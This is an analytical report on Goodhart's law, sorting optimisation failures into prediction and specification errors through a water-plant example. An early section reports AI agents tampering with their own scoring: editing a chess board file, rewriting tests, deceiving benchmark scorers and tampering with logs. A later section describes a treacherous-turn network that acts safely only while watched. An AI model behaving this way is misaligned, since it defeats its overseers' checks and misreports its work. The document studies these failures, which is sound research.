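Africa and Ting also prove how strong the incentive to tamper is in the simplest case. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, tampering is always available and always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r per step, where r is below 1. Tampering at every step earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Doing one step of honest work first earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future. The result depends on tampering carrying no penalty and always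 working, conditions that many designers can prevent.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. In a comparison group, the models still graded themselves, but the grade did not affect the reward. Their summarising grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, a wrong estimate that could not raise the reward, and using the grade as the reward added the rest.

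### Agents that alter their own scoring

Much more capable systems now do this without anyone training them to grade themselves. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but in 88 per cent of its runs it hacked the game's environment by editing the file that stored the board. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is closer to tampering with the inputs, since the rule for what counts as a win stayed the same. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses the other kind of tampering as a test bed. Its models can rewrite the function that tests their code, and replace the real checks with statements that always pass.

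*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days trying to trick a benchmark's scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

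How often this happens varies widely between models. The security firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports reward hacking rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates also include agents that crossed boundaries or undermined the purpose of the task, so they don't measure tampering alone.

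Some of these agents evidently don't mistake a passed test for a finished task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the written reasoning of OpenAI models during training. One model wrote that the tests only check what a program returns, so it could skip the work and report success. Another wrote, "This hack can satisfy the test." A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted, but it would be odd to describe these cases as failed attempts to do the task.

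### Treating only the sample

At the water plant, the same action can come from either error. Suppose the plant samples water from a narrow pipe, and the planner can treat that pipe alone with very little chlorine. The specification counts either infections in the town or bacteria in the sample.

| What the planner does | Specification counts | Predicted infections | Real infections | Predicted bacteria in sample | Real bacteria in sample |
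|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts too little chlorine in the main supply | Infections | 3 | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Treats only the sampling pipe, with a wrong map of the pipes | Infections | 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats only the sampling pipe, with a correct map | Bacteria in sample | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the planner has misjudged what the dose does, as it did after the wet autumn. In the middle row, its map wrongly shows the sampling pipe feeding the town. It opens the wrong valve while trying to reduce infections, for the same sort of reason that the dog presses the barometer, and a correct map would stop it. In the bottom row, the planner has a correct map and correctly predicts that opening the same valve will make the same sixty people ill, but it opens the valve anyway because its specification takes no account of them.

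An engineer who looks only at the samples will notice something wrong in the top row and nothing in the other two.

### Scoring the world instead of the sensor

An obvious fix for the bottom row is to define the goal over states of the world instead of sensor readings. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose faulty GPS receiver can make the car appear to have arrived. If the reward depends on the GPS reading, the car can get the same reward by exploiting the fault as by driving there, but it gains nothing from the fault if the reward depends on its actual location.

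But no computer program has direct access to where the car is, and the closest available substitute is the system's own estimate. Everitt and colleagues develop a proposal by Bill Hibbard in which the reward function takes the agent's *beliefs* about the world as input, and the sensors serve only to keep those beliefs accurate. An agent that tapes fake diamonds to its lens still believes, correctly, that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward.

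This removes the incentive to fool the sensor, but the objective now depends on the world model. At the water plant, a planner that scores plans by predicted infections won't knowingly treat only the sampling pipe. If its map is wrong, it will still do so by mistake and score that plan well.

The agent's behaviour can depend on how its model represents beliefs, as well as on whether those beliefs are true. The reward function has to take the model's internal representation as input, and two models can represent the same belief differently. For example, 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 might be encoded as (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in another. If retraining replaces one with the other and the reward function stays the same, the agent will start pursuing the opposite of what it pursued before, although nothing in the world has changed. Everitt and colleagues show that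 an agent which plans around such changes may have a reason to stop anyone from updating its world model. An agent that plans as though its current model will stay in use lacks that reason.

The model must also represent the thing the designers care about. When a model is trained to predict future observations, tracking real diamonds improves its predictions only if they can affect what it observes later. In Rocks and Diamonds they can, because the agent can clear the fake ones from its view. Similarly, tracking infections helps a water plant's model make predictions if the plant receives hospital reports. If no report ever arrives, the model could predict every sample perfectly without representing infections, and a reward function would then have no representation of infections to use as input.

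### Whether learning the causes helps

If causal Goodhart were always a prediction error, learning the correct causal structure would cure it. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka and colleagues conclude that a system that learns from data without taking its causal structure into account ends up with a proxy that diverges from the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, where a further factor influences both the proxy and the goal; a new structure they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascade adapted from earlier work. This is evidence that ignoring causal structure can do harm, but it doesn't show that learning the structure removes the harm.

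Work on the "strength" of Goodhart's law may also miss failures that only interventions cause. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law (2025)* models optimisation as a rising threshold on the proxy, as the theorems about heavy-tailed noise do. It distinguishes a strong form of the law, in which the goal falls to its minimum, from a weak form, in which proxy and goal stop being correlated. The law is absent if the two stay correlated and the goal rises to its maximum. But raising a threshold selects cases rather than changing them. Basketball skill could pass this test as a proxy for height, because selecting better players might keep yielding taller ones, even though practice wouldn't make anyone taller.

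Ashton's dog is better evidence that causal information can help, since DQN stopped pressing the button once it could see the pressure. But A2C avoided the mistake without that information, so a learner can sometimes do so just by experiencing the results of its own actions. Neither result applies to a system that is scored on the reading itself, because knowing exactly what determines the score helps such a system raise it. A planner at the water plant that is scored on the bacteria count in the sample would use a corrected map of the pipes to find the sampling valve.

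## Where does adversarial Goodhart belong if an adversary can use any gap?

At the water plant, the planner treated the sampling pipe and left the town's water untreated. A separate company might do the same if the town paid it by test results. The taxonomy would call the first failure causal and the second adversarial, although the pipe, the tests and the infections are the same. Adversarial Goodhart is the only kind defined by who makes the proxy diverge from the goal, and its definition leaves open how they do so. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, similarly objects that the adversarial category is very broad, and that it is about agents while regressional and extremal Goodhart are about statistics, which makes it hard to show that the kinds don't overlap.

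### Exploiting a selection and answering an incentive

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two families of adversarial failure. In the first, an agent knows which metric a regulator will select on and prepares the ground in advance. They name their model of this after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. With G for a goal, M for a metric, and subscripts for the regulator and the agent, the model is

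M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

X is the noise in the regulator's metric. The agent first keeps only states with a high M_A, and the regulator then picks those with a high M_R.

Suppose G_R, G_A and X are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent keeps only the states in which G_A and X have the same sign. This gains it nothing at first, because G_A still averages zero. The regulator then picks the states with the highest M_R, all of which have X = 1 and therefore G_A = 1. If the agent had not selected first, half of them would have had G_A = −1. Manheim and Garrabrant say that M_A and G_A are uncorrelated until the regulator selects, which is true if X averages zero.

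In this small example, the regulator loses only if the two goals conflict. With normally distributed noise, it loses even when they don't, because selecting for a high product favours values of X far from zero. The agent's selection therefore makes the metric noisier, and the regulator gets less of what it wanted.

In the second family, *cobra effects*, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward, which adds M_R to the agent's goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Hardly anyone had bred cobras before the reward, so the number of dead cobras had been a fair measure of hunting. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal* cobra effect because the agent intervenes on a cause of the metric. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects. For example, a school that the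 government paid for exam results might admit only pupils who were likely to pass.

Both families use mechanisms that earlier sections described. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the list to cases without hostility, such as two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In a comment on the reply to Garrabrant, Manheim said the paper's point was that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

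Manheim allows two routes to such a failure. Either the agent's objective stops matching its goal, or the relationship it has learned between actions, metric and goal changes. The first is close to specification error and the second to prediction error. He assigns regressional and extremal failures to the first route and causal failures to the second, though each of them can come from either error. His account still implies that an adversary can use either route.

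### The case for prediction error

Manheim attributes all his multi-agent failures to "models that do not fully account for other agent behavior". If that is right, they are prediction errors, and a planner that foresaw how others would respond would choose a different plan. The economist Robert Lucas made the classic version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were fitting equations to past data and using them to simulate new policies, but the equations summarised decisions people had made under the old policy. People decide differently when policy changes, so a new policy changes the equations too.

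One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment, which he models in terms of output. Firms see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to local demand and produce more. Output therefore exceeds its normal level by

b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 per cent. Output is 1 per cent above normal whenever inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, and a statistician will find a stable relation between the two. A government that trusts the relation might raise inflation permanently to 6 per cent, hoping for 2 per cent more output. Once people expect 6 per cent, output returns to normal.

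Even b depends on policy. It is proportional to the share of unexpected price changes that comes from individual markets. If local and general price changes have equal variances, that share is one half. If an erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, the share falls to a quarter, and b halves as firms learn to read less into a higher price. The government's forecast then fails even though nobody is trying to defeat the government. Lucas thought that such responses could be forecast if policy followed a rule that the public understood, so secrecy, which may make a policy harder to game, also makes the response harder to predict.

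Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as *performative prediction*. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that the world produces once somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. They illustrate it with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the real probability is

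½ + μX + εθX

where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Take μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = 1. A model fitted to old data predicts 70 per cent, but using it raises the real chance to 74. Retraining gives a prediction of 74 per cent and a real chance of 74.8. The two meet at 75 per cent, where the model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best fit to the data it produces.

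Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too much when the model changes. This covers the special case of people who alter their data to please a classifier. The proof doesn't rely on a model of what those people want, so engineers can sometimes correct for gaming just by retraining after it happens. Hennessy and Goodhart instead correct for it in advance, by testing each candidate formula on the data as applicants would alter them in response.

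Designers may also want people to respond usefully. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if skill leads people to contribute and contributing doesn't add to their skill. The paper defines improvement as the average change in true quality Y after people adapt to the classifier.

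They prove that finding a classifier that produces improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find such a classifier or correctly report that none exists. Suppose also that one of two variables, A and B, directly causes the other, but we don't know which. We could use the procedure to look for a classifier that improves B when people can change only A. If A causes B, the procedure will find one. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the procedure will report that none exists. Repeating this for each link would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect.

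Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results as such, since experiments can establish causes. A good classifier can also use features that aren't causes. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can encourage learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Predicting how people will respond therefore requires knowing how hard each action is for them as well as what it causes, and may also require knowing what they believe. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who are unsure of both the classifier and how their features affect one another. When they are certain of neither, even working out their own best response is computationally difficult.

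### The case for specification error

An accurate forecast of gaming helps only if the planner counts the gamed result as a failure. Manheim quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the view that one can think of specification gaming as "errors in specifying the objective, period". The theorem about incentives is consistent with this view because it assumes that the designer cares about Y. A company that wanted only high scores from its own classifier would have no reason to discourage applicants' tricks, even if it could forecast them all.

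Performative prediction also supports this side. A stable model can correctly predict defaults that its own predictions bring about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events but still make forecasts computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such predictors are valuable. They may not be. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the usual methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest loss.

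The coin shows how the loss can be at fault. At the stable point, the model correctly predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and its average squared error is 0.188. But the model with the lowest squared error, 0.183, predicts 83 per cent when the real chance is 77. Overstating the chance makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Someone who wanted honest forecasts would prefer the stable model, so squared error is the wrong specification here, although it was a good one for a coin unaffected by predictions.

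### A supplier who knows the tests

Suppose a town can either pay its water supplier a bonus for clean tests at a published list of taps or buy new filters for the whole supply. If offered the bonus, the supplier would only flush the pipes to the listed taps. A planner that doesn't foresee this expects the bonus to make all the water cleaner.

| Specification counts | Foresees the flushing | Prediction for bonus | Prediction for filters | Choice | Real infections |
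|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | No | 10 infections | 20 infections | Bonus | 60 |
| Infections | Yes | 60 infections | 20 infections | Filters | 20 |
| Clean tests | No | 95% clean | 90% clean | Bonus | 60 |
| Clean tests | Yes | 100% clean | 90% clean | Bonus | 60 |

If the specification counts infections, a planner that foresees the flushing won't choose the bonus, so the failure was a prediction error. If it counts clean tests, foreseeing the flushing makes the bonus look even better. The planner in the third row has both errors, and it would still choose the bonus if only one were fixed.

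Real suppliers have done something similar. According to The Journalist's Resource, until 2016 US federal rules required most community water systems to notify residents when 5 per cent of a month's samples tested positive for coliform bacteria. A system with 3 positives in 40 samples is at 7.5 per cent, but 30 more samples from taps it expects to be clean would bring it down to 4.3 per cent. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems from 1993 to 2003, found evidence of strategic oversampling, especially among the systems with the most to gain. This evidence doesn't show which error the regulators made. They may have failed to foresee the extra samples, or they may have treated a low percentage as success in itself.

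A planner can also lose to an adversary without making either error. If the supplier would game every arrangement the town can afford, a planner with perfect foresight and the right goal will pick the least bad one, and the town will still get worse water than it would from an honest supplier. The shortfall is zero because the planner expected this result.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

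Ordinary testing measures a model's average error, which can hide large errors on rare inputs. When an adversary can choose the input, the model's largest error matters most, however rare that input normally is. A model that is right about 9,999 in 10,000 ways of contaminating a reservoir is excellent for predicting accidents, but it is no use against a saboteur who knows the exception. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* gives the milder example of chess engines that choose the openings their opponent plays worst.

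One of Manheim's models applies this to noise. The victim wants a high x, but sees only a noisy reading of it and picks the highest reading. The opponent wants a low x and knows which cases have noisier readings. In the earlier example of 100 plans, where value and noise each had a variance of 1, the top-scoring plan was worth about 1.8. An opponent who chooses which plans the victim sees can fill the list with plans whose noise has a variance of 9, without changing the value of any plan. The top score then rises from 3.5 to about 7.9, while the expected value of the top-scoring plan falls to 0.8.

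An adversary also removes the protection that a weak search normally gives. If a flaw affects one plan in 10,000, a planner that compares ten random plans has about a one-in-1,000 chance of encountering it. A supplier who knows about the flaw can exploit it in the first proposal, whether it is in the forecast or in the score.

The adversary still has to find the error and be able to produce the input that triggers it. A water company, for example, can't exploit a model's mistakes about earthquakes. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, suggests that adversaries may favour extreme values of the proxy, because controlling a few unusual cases is easier than controlling every case.

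### An adversary inside the system

The adversary may also be a trained network, or something a search has found. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one that does its own optimising.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies the *treacherous turn* as adversarial Goodhart. In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to take over. The true goal V is that the system does what people want forever. The proxy U is that it does what people want in training, where it can't take over. The competing goal W is whatever the system wants for itself. A system that wants W has a reason to score well on U, because that puts it in a position to get W.

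The post treats a problem with the *universal prior* the same way. The universal prior is a theoretical prediction method that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program with its own aims could predict accurately for a long time, gain influence over the forecasts, and then use them to manipulate the world.

Suppose engineers train a network to set the water plant's chlorine dose, using an accurate world model and a specification that counts every kind of illness. The network somehow acquires the aim of using as much chlorine as possible. It chooses safe doses while the engineers check each one, because they would otherwise retrain it, and raises the dose when they stop checking. During training, the world model correctly predicts that the doses are safe, and the specification correctly gives them full marks. A better model of chlorine or a longer list of harms would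 not change those marks. The network that misread brown water also failed to pursue its specification, but a test with clay in the river would have exposed that failure, whereas this network passes any test it recognises as a test.

One could still call this a prediction error by the engineers, who expected the network to keep behaving as it had. If putting the network in charge counts as a plan, a world model that covered the network's own workings would predict the overdoses, and the specification would reject the plan. But improving the model of the river and the pipes would not add those workings to it. Fitting a model to the network's past behaviour would not reveal them either, because an honest network would have behaved the same way.

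If the internal adversary is part of the world model, as in the universal prior, its eventual false forecast is a prediction error by definition. Selecting the model with the best record doesn't exclude the adversary, since it aims for a good record. If the adversary is instead part of a learned reward model, its eventual false reward estimate is a specification error by definition, and selecting for the best record doesn't exclude it there either.

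A verifier that checks every plan constrains a treacherous network just as it constrains a mistaken one. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a search for a way to reach Mars that returns a plan to build a superintelligence, which gets you to Mars and also kills you. The network could get such a plan past the verifier only if the world model mispredicted the plan's effects or the specification wrongly allowed them. The network is therefore in the same position as the water supplier, except that it writes every proposal the verifier sees.

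## Is the line between predicting and specifying fixed?

The earlier sections assigned each failure to a planner's world model or to its specification, which assumes that people agree on the line between the two. Two published attempts to sort the four kinds of Goodhart failure give some reason to doubt this, because one treats nearly all of them as faults in an objective and the other treats all of them as mistaken beliefs.

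### Two sortings that disagree

The first sorting appeared on a forum for AI alignment research. It distinguishes five versions of an objective, from what the designers want to what the agent does, and something can go wrong between each version and the next. The *ideal* specification is a perfect description of what the designers want. The *model* specification is the closest approximation that a chosen formalism can express, such as the best reward function over a given set of states. The *design* specification is the objective the designers actually state, the *implementation* specification is the code that runs, and the *revealed* specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour.

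| Gap | What goes wrong | Kind of Goodhart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't express exactly what the designers want | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designers state a worse objective than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent can tamper with whatever produces its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent doesn't do what its code rewards | None (a robustness problem) |

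A boat-racing video game provides an example of extremal Goodhart. The designers rewarded the game's score and expected the boat to follow the course, but the agent scored more by driving in circles and repeatedly hitting the same few reward blocks. Adversarial Goodhart has no row of its own because an adversary can exploit any difference between the ideal specification and the implementation.

The people who proposed this sorting have doubts about two of these placements. A badly chosen formalism could be wrong in systematic ways, in which case the first gap would produce extremal failures too. They are also unsure how adversarial Goodhart fits in.

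The second sorting comes from the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about a causal diagram. The diagram runs from an intervention to a target, which is what the person cares about, and from the target to a measure of it. The person can be wrong about three aspects of it:

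- *Structure* is which variables matter and which of them cause which. Researchers developed Alzheimer's drugs against amyloid plaques, for example, but the plaques may be only a symptom of the disease.
- *Function* is how strongly one variable affects another. Biologists once expected an animal's resting metabolism to grow as its mass to the power 2/3, until Max Kleiber found a power of 3/4. For an animal 10,000 times heavier than another, the old rule predicts about 460 times the metabolism and Kleiber's predicts 1,000 times.
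- *Randomness* is the distribution of the chance components. Someone who wrongly assumes that very severe accidents are vanishingly rare will prepare too little for them.

Each belief can fail for three reasons. The person may have learned it wrongly, the world may have changed before they acted, or the action may have changed the relation. Mateusz notes that the third is strictly speaking impossible, since setting a variable doesn't alter the diagram. It seems to happen only when the diagram omits something that the action also affects.

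Causal Goodhart is then a mistake about structure, and extremal Goodhart is a mistake about function. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the world changes between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target.

### Whose error it is

The two sortings disagree partly because they count different parties' errors. According to Mateusz, a Goodhart failure occurs when the change in the target falls short of our expectations and we then see that we should have intervened differently. This definition requires a failed expectation, so it excludes any failure that somebody correctly foresaw. It also takes the person's preferences over the target as given, so the person can't be wrong about the goal. The claim that every Goodhart failure is a mistaken belief therefore follows largely from this definition. The other sorting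 starts from an agent that pursues whatever objective it receives, and classifies failures by where that objective went wrong.

In the boat race, the designers always wanted a fast lap, but they mispredicted what an agent would do if they rewarded the score. The agent made no prediction error, because circling did earn more points. One can also think of the designers as planners whose plan was to deploy an agent with a certain objective. The specification error in the agent is then a prediction error by the designers. The same is true of tampering, and of any loophole that the designers fail to foresee and the planner finds.

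This removes most, but not all, of the conflict. The Doom controller that made simulated fireballs vanish had the right objective, but its learned simulation was wrong. Under the first sorting, this could only count as a robustness problem, although it is extremal Goodhart in a world model. The sorting is therefore incomplete for planners that learn their world models, whichever party's errors we count.

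Designers may also knowingly use a flawed specification. A town that expects its water supplier to game the tests may still pay it based on the results, because every other arrangement the town can afford is worse. The stated objective differs from the ideal one, yet nobody holds a mistaken belief. By Mateusz's definition this isn't a Goodhart failure, since the town would do the same again.

The definitions in the rest of this discussion cover the planner's errors. If they covered the designers' errors instead, almost every unwelcome surprise would count as a prediction error, and the classification would be little help in deciding which component to repair.

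### Moving harm across the line

Even for a single planner, the designers have some choice about where to put their knowledge. Suppose they want the water plant to do no harm, and they have a formula *h* that converts the concentration of by-products, *x*, into the number of people who will fall ill.

They could make the formula the last step of the world model, which would then predict illnesses, and write a short specification that subtracts one point for each illness. Or they could end the world model at the concentration and put the formula in the specification. Either way, a plan that leads to concentration *x* scores −*h*(*x*), so both versions of the plant always choose the same dose.

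Now suppose the formula wrongly implies that the chosen concentration makes nobody ill, and 40 people fall ill. In the first version, the planner predicted no illnesses, so the whole 40-point shortfall is a prediction error. In the second, it predicted the concentration correctly but scored it as harmless, so the whole shortfall is a specification error. The plant does the same thing in both versions. The division can depend on the order in which one corrects two errors, as explained in an earlier section, but here there is only one mistake.

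The step can also be moved when illness is partly a matter of chance. The specification's score for a concentration is then the average score over the possible numbers of illnesses:

R̂(x) = Σ P̂(h | x) × (−h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *h*. This looks like a specification, but it contains a forecast.

The line becomes definite once the designers decide what counts as an outcome, and they can have good reasons for deciding either way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model with more abstract states may make some specifications easier to express and some plans easier to verify, but may also make predictions less accurate. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust formal version of this rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts. Designers could instead require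 the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need to extract its beliefs reliably, which is difficult in a black-box system.

Sometimes a broader specification is easier to write. Engineers may be unable to formally define correct object classification for a car's vision system, but they can formally define safe driving for the whole car. That specification can forbid collisions without defining what each object looks like.

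The paper's full scale of specifications runs from the least safety to the most:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate safety by intuition |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with learned components that tie human concepts to physical states |
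| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want |

At level 2, the written rule can be as short as "do no harm" because the system that interprets it supplies the rest, but at level 6 people have to write out the rest.

Level 4 separates the rule from the meaning of its words. For instance, the rule might forbid running a pump while a person is inside the tank, with a neural network used to identify which physical states contain a person. If the network fails to identify a diver in a dark wetsuit, the error is in the connection between the word "person" and the physical state. The rule is still the one the designers wanted, and the world model may have every physical detail right.

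### What the words refer to

This connection, called *grounding*, determines which states of the world model count as instances of a word in the specification. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats it as a separate step. An agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then a description that the designers supplied in advance has to be matched to objects in that model.

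*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, explains why this is difficult even in principle. People care about things like trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. These inferred things are *latent variables* in a person's model of the world. An AI system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

In the essay's example, somebody wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants this to be true, not just to believe it, so an AI system can't satisfy the wish through deception. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy it. The system could adopt the person's model, in which ghosts exist, but its predictions might be less accurate. If it uses a better model, that model may not include the thing the person values.

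Many concepts refer to something. Trees, for example, are a recurring pattern, and examining one tells you something about the others. The essay argues that even an alien with a radically different model could recognise such a pattern, because it helps with prediction. This is a reason to expect some of our concepts to appear in any good world model, but it doesn't show that the concepts that matter most to us, such as harm, will be among them.

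The essay also describes a hypothetical AI system that grounds a value in people's impressions. The system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice a massacre that no picture shows. The system may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. A later essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, says that all four kinds of Goodhart failure help make the problem hard, because optimising an approximation of people's values is seldom good enough.

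A grounding that works can also break when the planner's model improves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its predictions improve, but it may no longer be able to tell whether it has met its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in the agent's model.

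One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because it gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors.

He proposes translating between the two models. A map φ gives, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to. A second map goes in the opposite direction. A computer search chooses both maps so that each model imitates the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting one step there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match.

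In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The best result from ten runs of the search was, almost exactly:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
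| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and every other square is worth zero, as one would hope.

A small change to the goal makes the translation less convincing. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent on the third of the four squares. The same map gives a value of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about one half to the middle one. This is right if they meant "one step from the right-hand end", but wrong if they meant "two steps from the left-hand end". With four squares, both descriptions refer to the same square, so the designers had no reason to choose between them. The map relies only on the two models' predictions, which don't show what the designers had in mind.

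### Whether grounding errors are a third kind

One could argue that faulty grounding is neither a prediction error nor a specification error. Suppose the water plant's world model contains a variable labelled "infected people" that tracks only the cases one clinic reports. The specification subtracts a point for each infected person, as the designers intended. The planner predicts that the variable will be 3, and the clinic reports three cases, but sixty people in the town are ill.

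If we read the variable by its label, the model predicted 3 infections when there were 60, which is a prediction error. If we read it by what it tracks, the model correctly predicted 3 reports, and the specification error was to treat reports as people. Under either reading, these two kinds of error account for the whole shortfall, so grounding errors don't add a third term. But naming them separately is useful when planning a repair, because neither more clinic data nor a clearer definition of infection would help. The engineers need to connect the word "infection" to a different variable, which they may first have to add.

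The ghost example is harder to classify. If a wish refers to something that doesn't exist, there may be no true value to compare with an outcome's score. The problem is then in what the person wants, and correcting the planner won't solve it. People can face the same problem in an ontological crisis, when they learn that something they valued doesn't exist and have to decide what to care about instead.

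### What choices leave open

A more general argument against a fixed line comes from decision theory and concerns what we can learn about an agent's beliefs and values from its choices alone.

1. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks its options by multiplying the probability of each possible state by the value of the result in that state, and adding up the products.
2. Multiplying a state's probability by some positive number, and dividing every value in that state by the same number, leaves the products unchanged.
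3. A different set of probabilities, with values adjusted to match, therefore leads to exactly the same choices.
4. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which set the agent has, unless they assume that the same result is worth the same in every state.

Suppose a planner has to pick a chlorine dose before it knows whether the autumn will be wet. A low dose leads to 10 illnesses in a dry autumn and 50 in a wet one. A high dose leads to 30 in a dry autumn and 20 in a wet one. In reality, one autumn in three is wet, and the designers consider every illness equally bad. The table compares two planners against the correct figures.

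| | Chance of a wet autumn | Points lost per illness, dry | Points lost per illness, wet | Expected loss, low dose | Expected loss, high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Planner B | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Correct figures | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 23.3 | 26.7 |

Both planners choose the high dose, although the low dose is better. Planner A has only a prediction error, because it expects too many wet autumns. Planner B has only a specification error, because it counts an illness in a wet autumn as twice as bad as one in a dry autumn. The two planners would make the same choice between any two options that don't affect the weather.

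Statisticians and economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) uses the same weights in an example about betting. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. We would normally conclude that they think the event has an even chance, but they might think its chance is one third and value the prize twice as much if it happens.

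He also describes a version from 1990 work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in which the event determines the exchange rate between two currencies. Two observers who record the person's bets in different currencies will infer different probabilities from the same choices.

The standard axioms of choice don't rule this out. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption of state-independent utility a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications". *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* likewise states that infinitely many probability distributions are consistent with the same preferences.

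### When plans change the odds

The planner in this report has an advantage over the bettor, because its plans can change how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a re-description multiplies the probability of each outcome o by a factor c(o), and divides the outcome's score by the same factor. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 for every plan *a*:

Σ P̂(o | a) c(o) = 1

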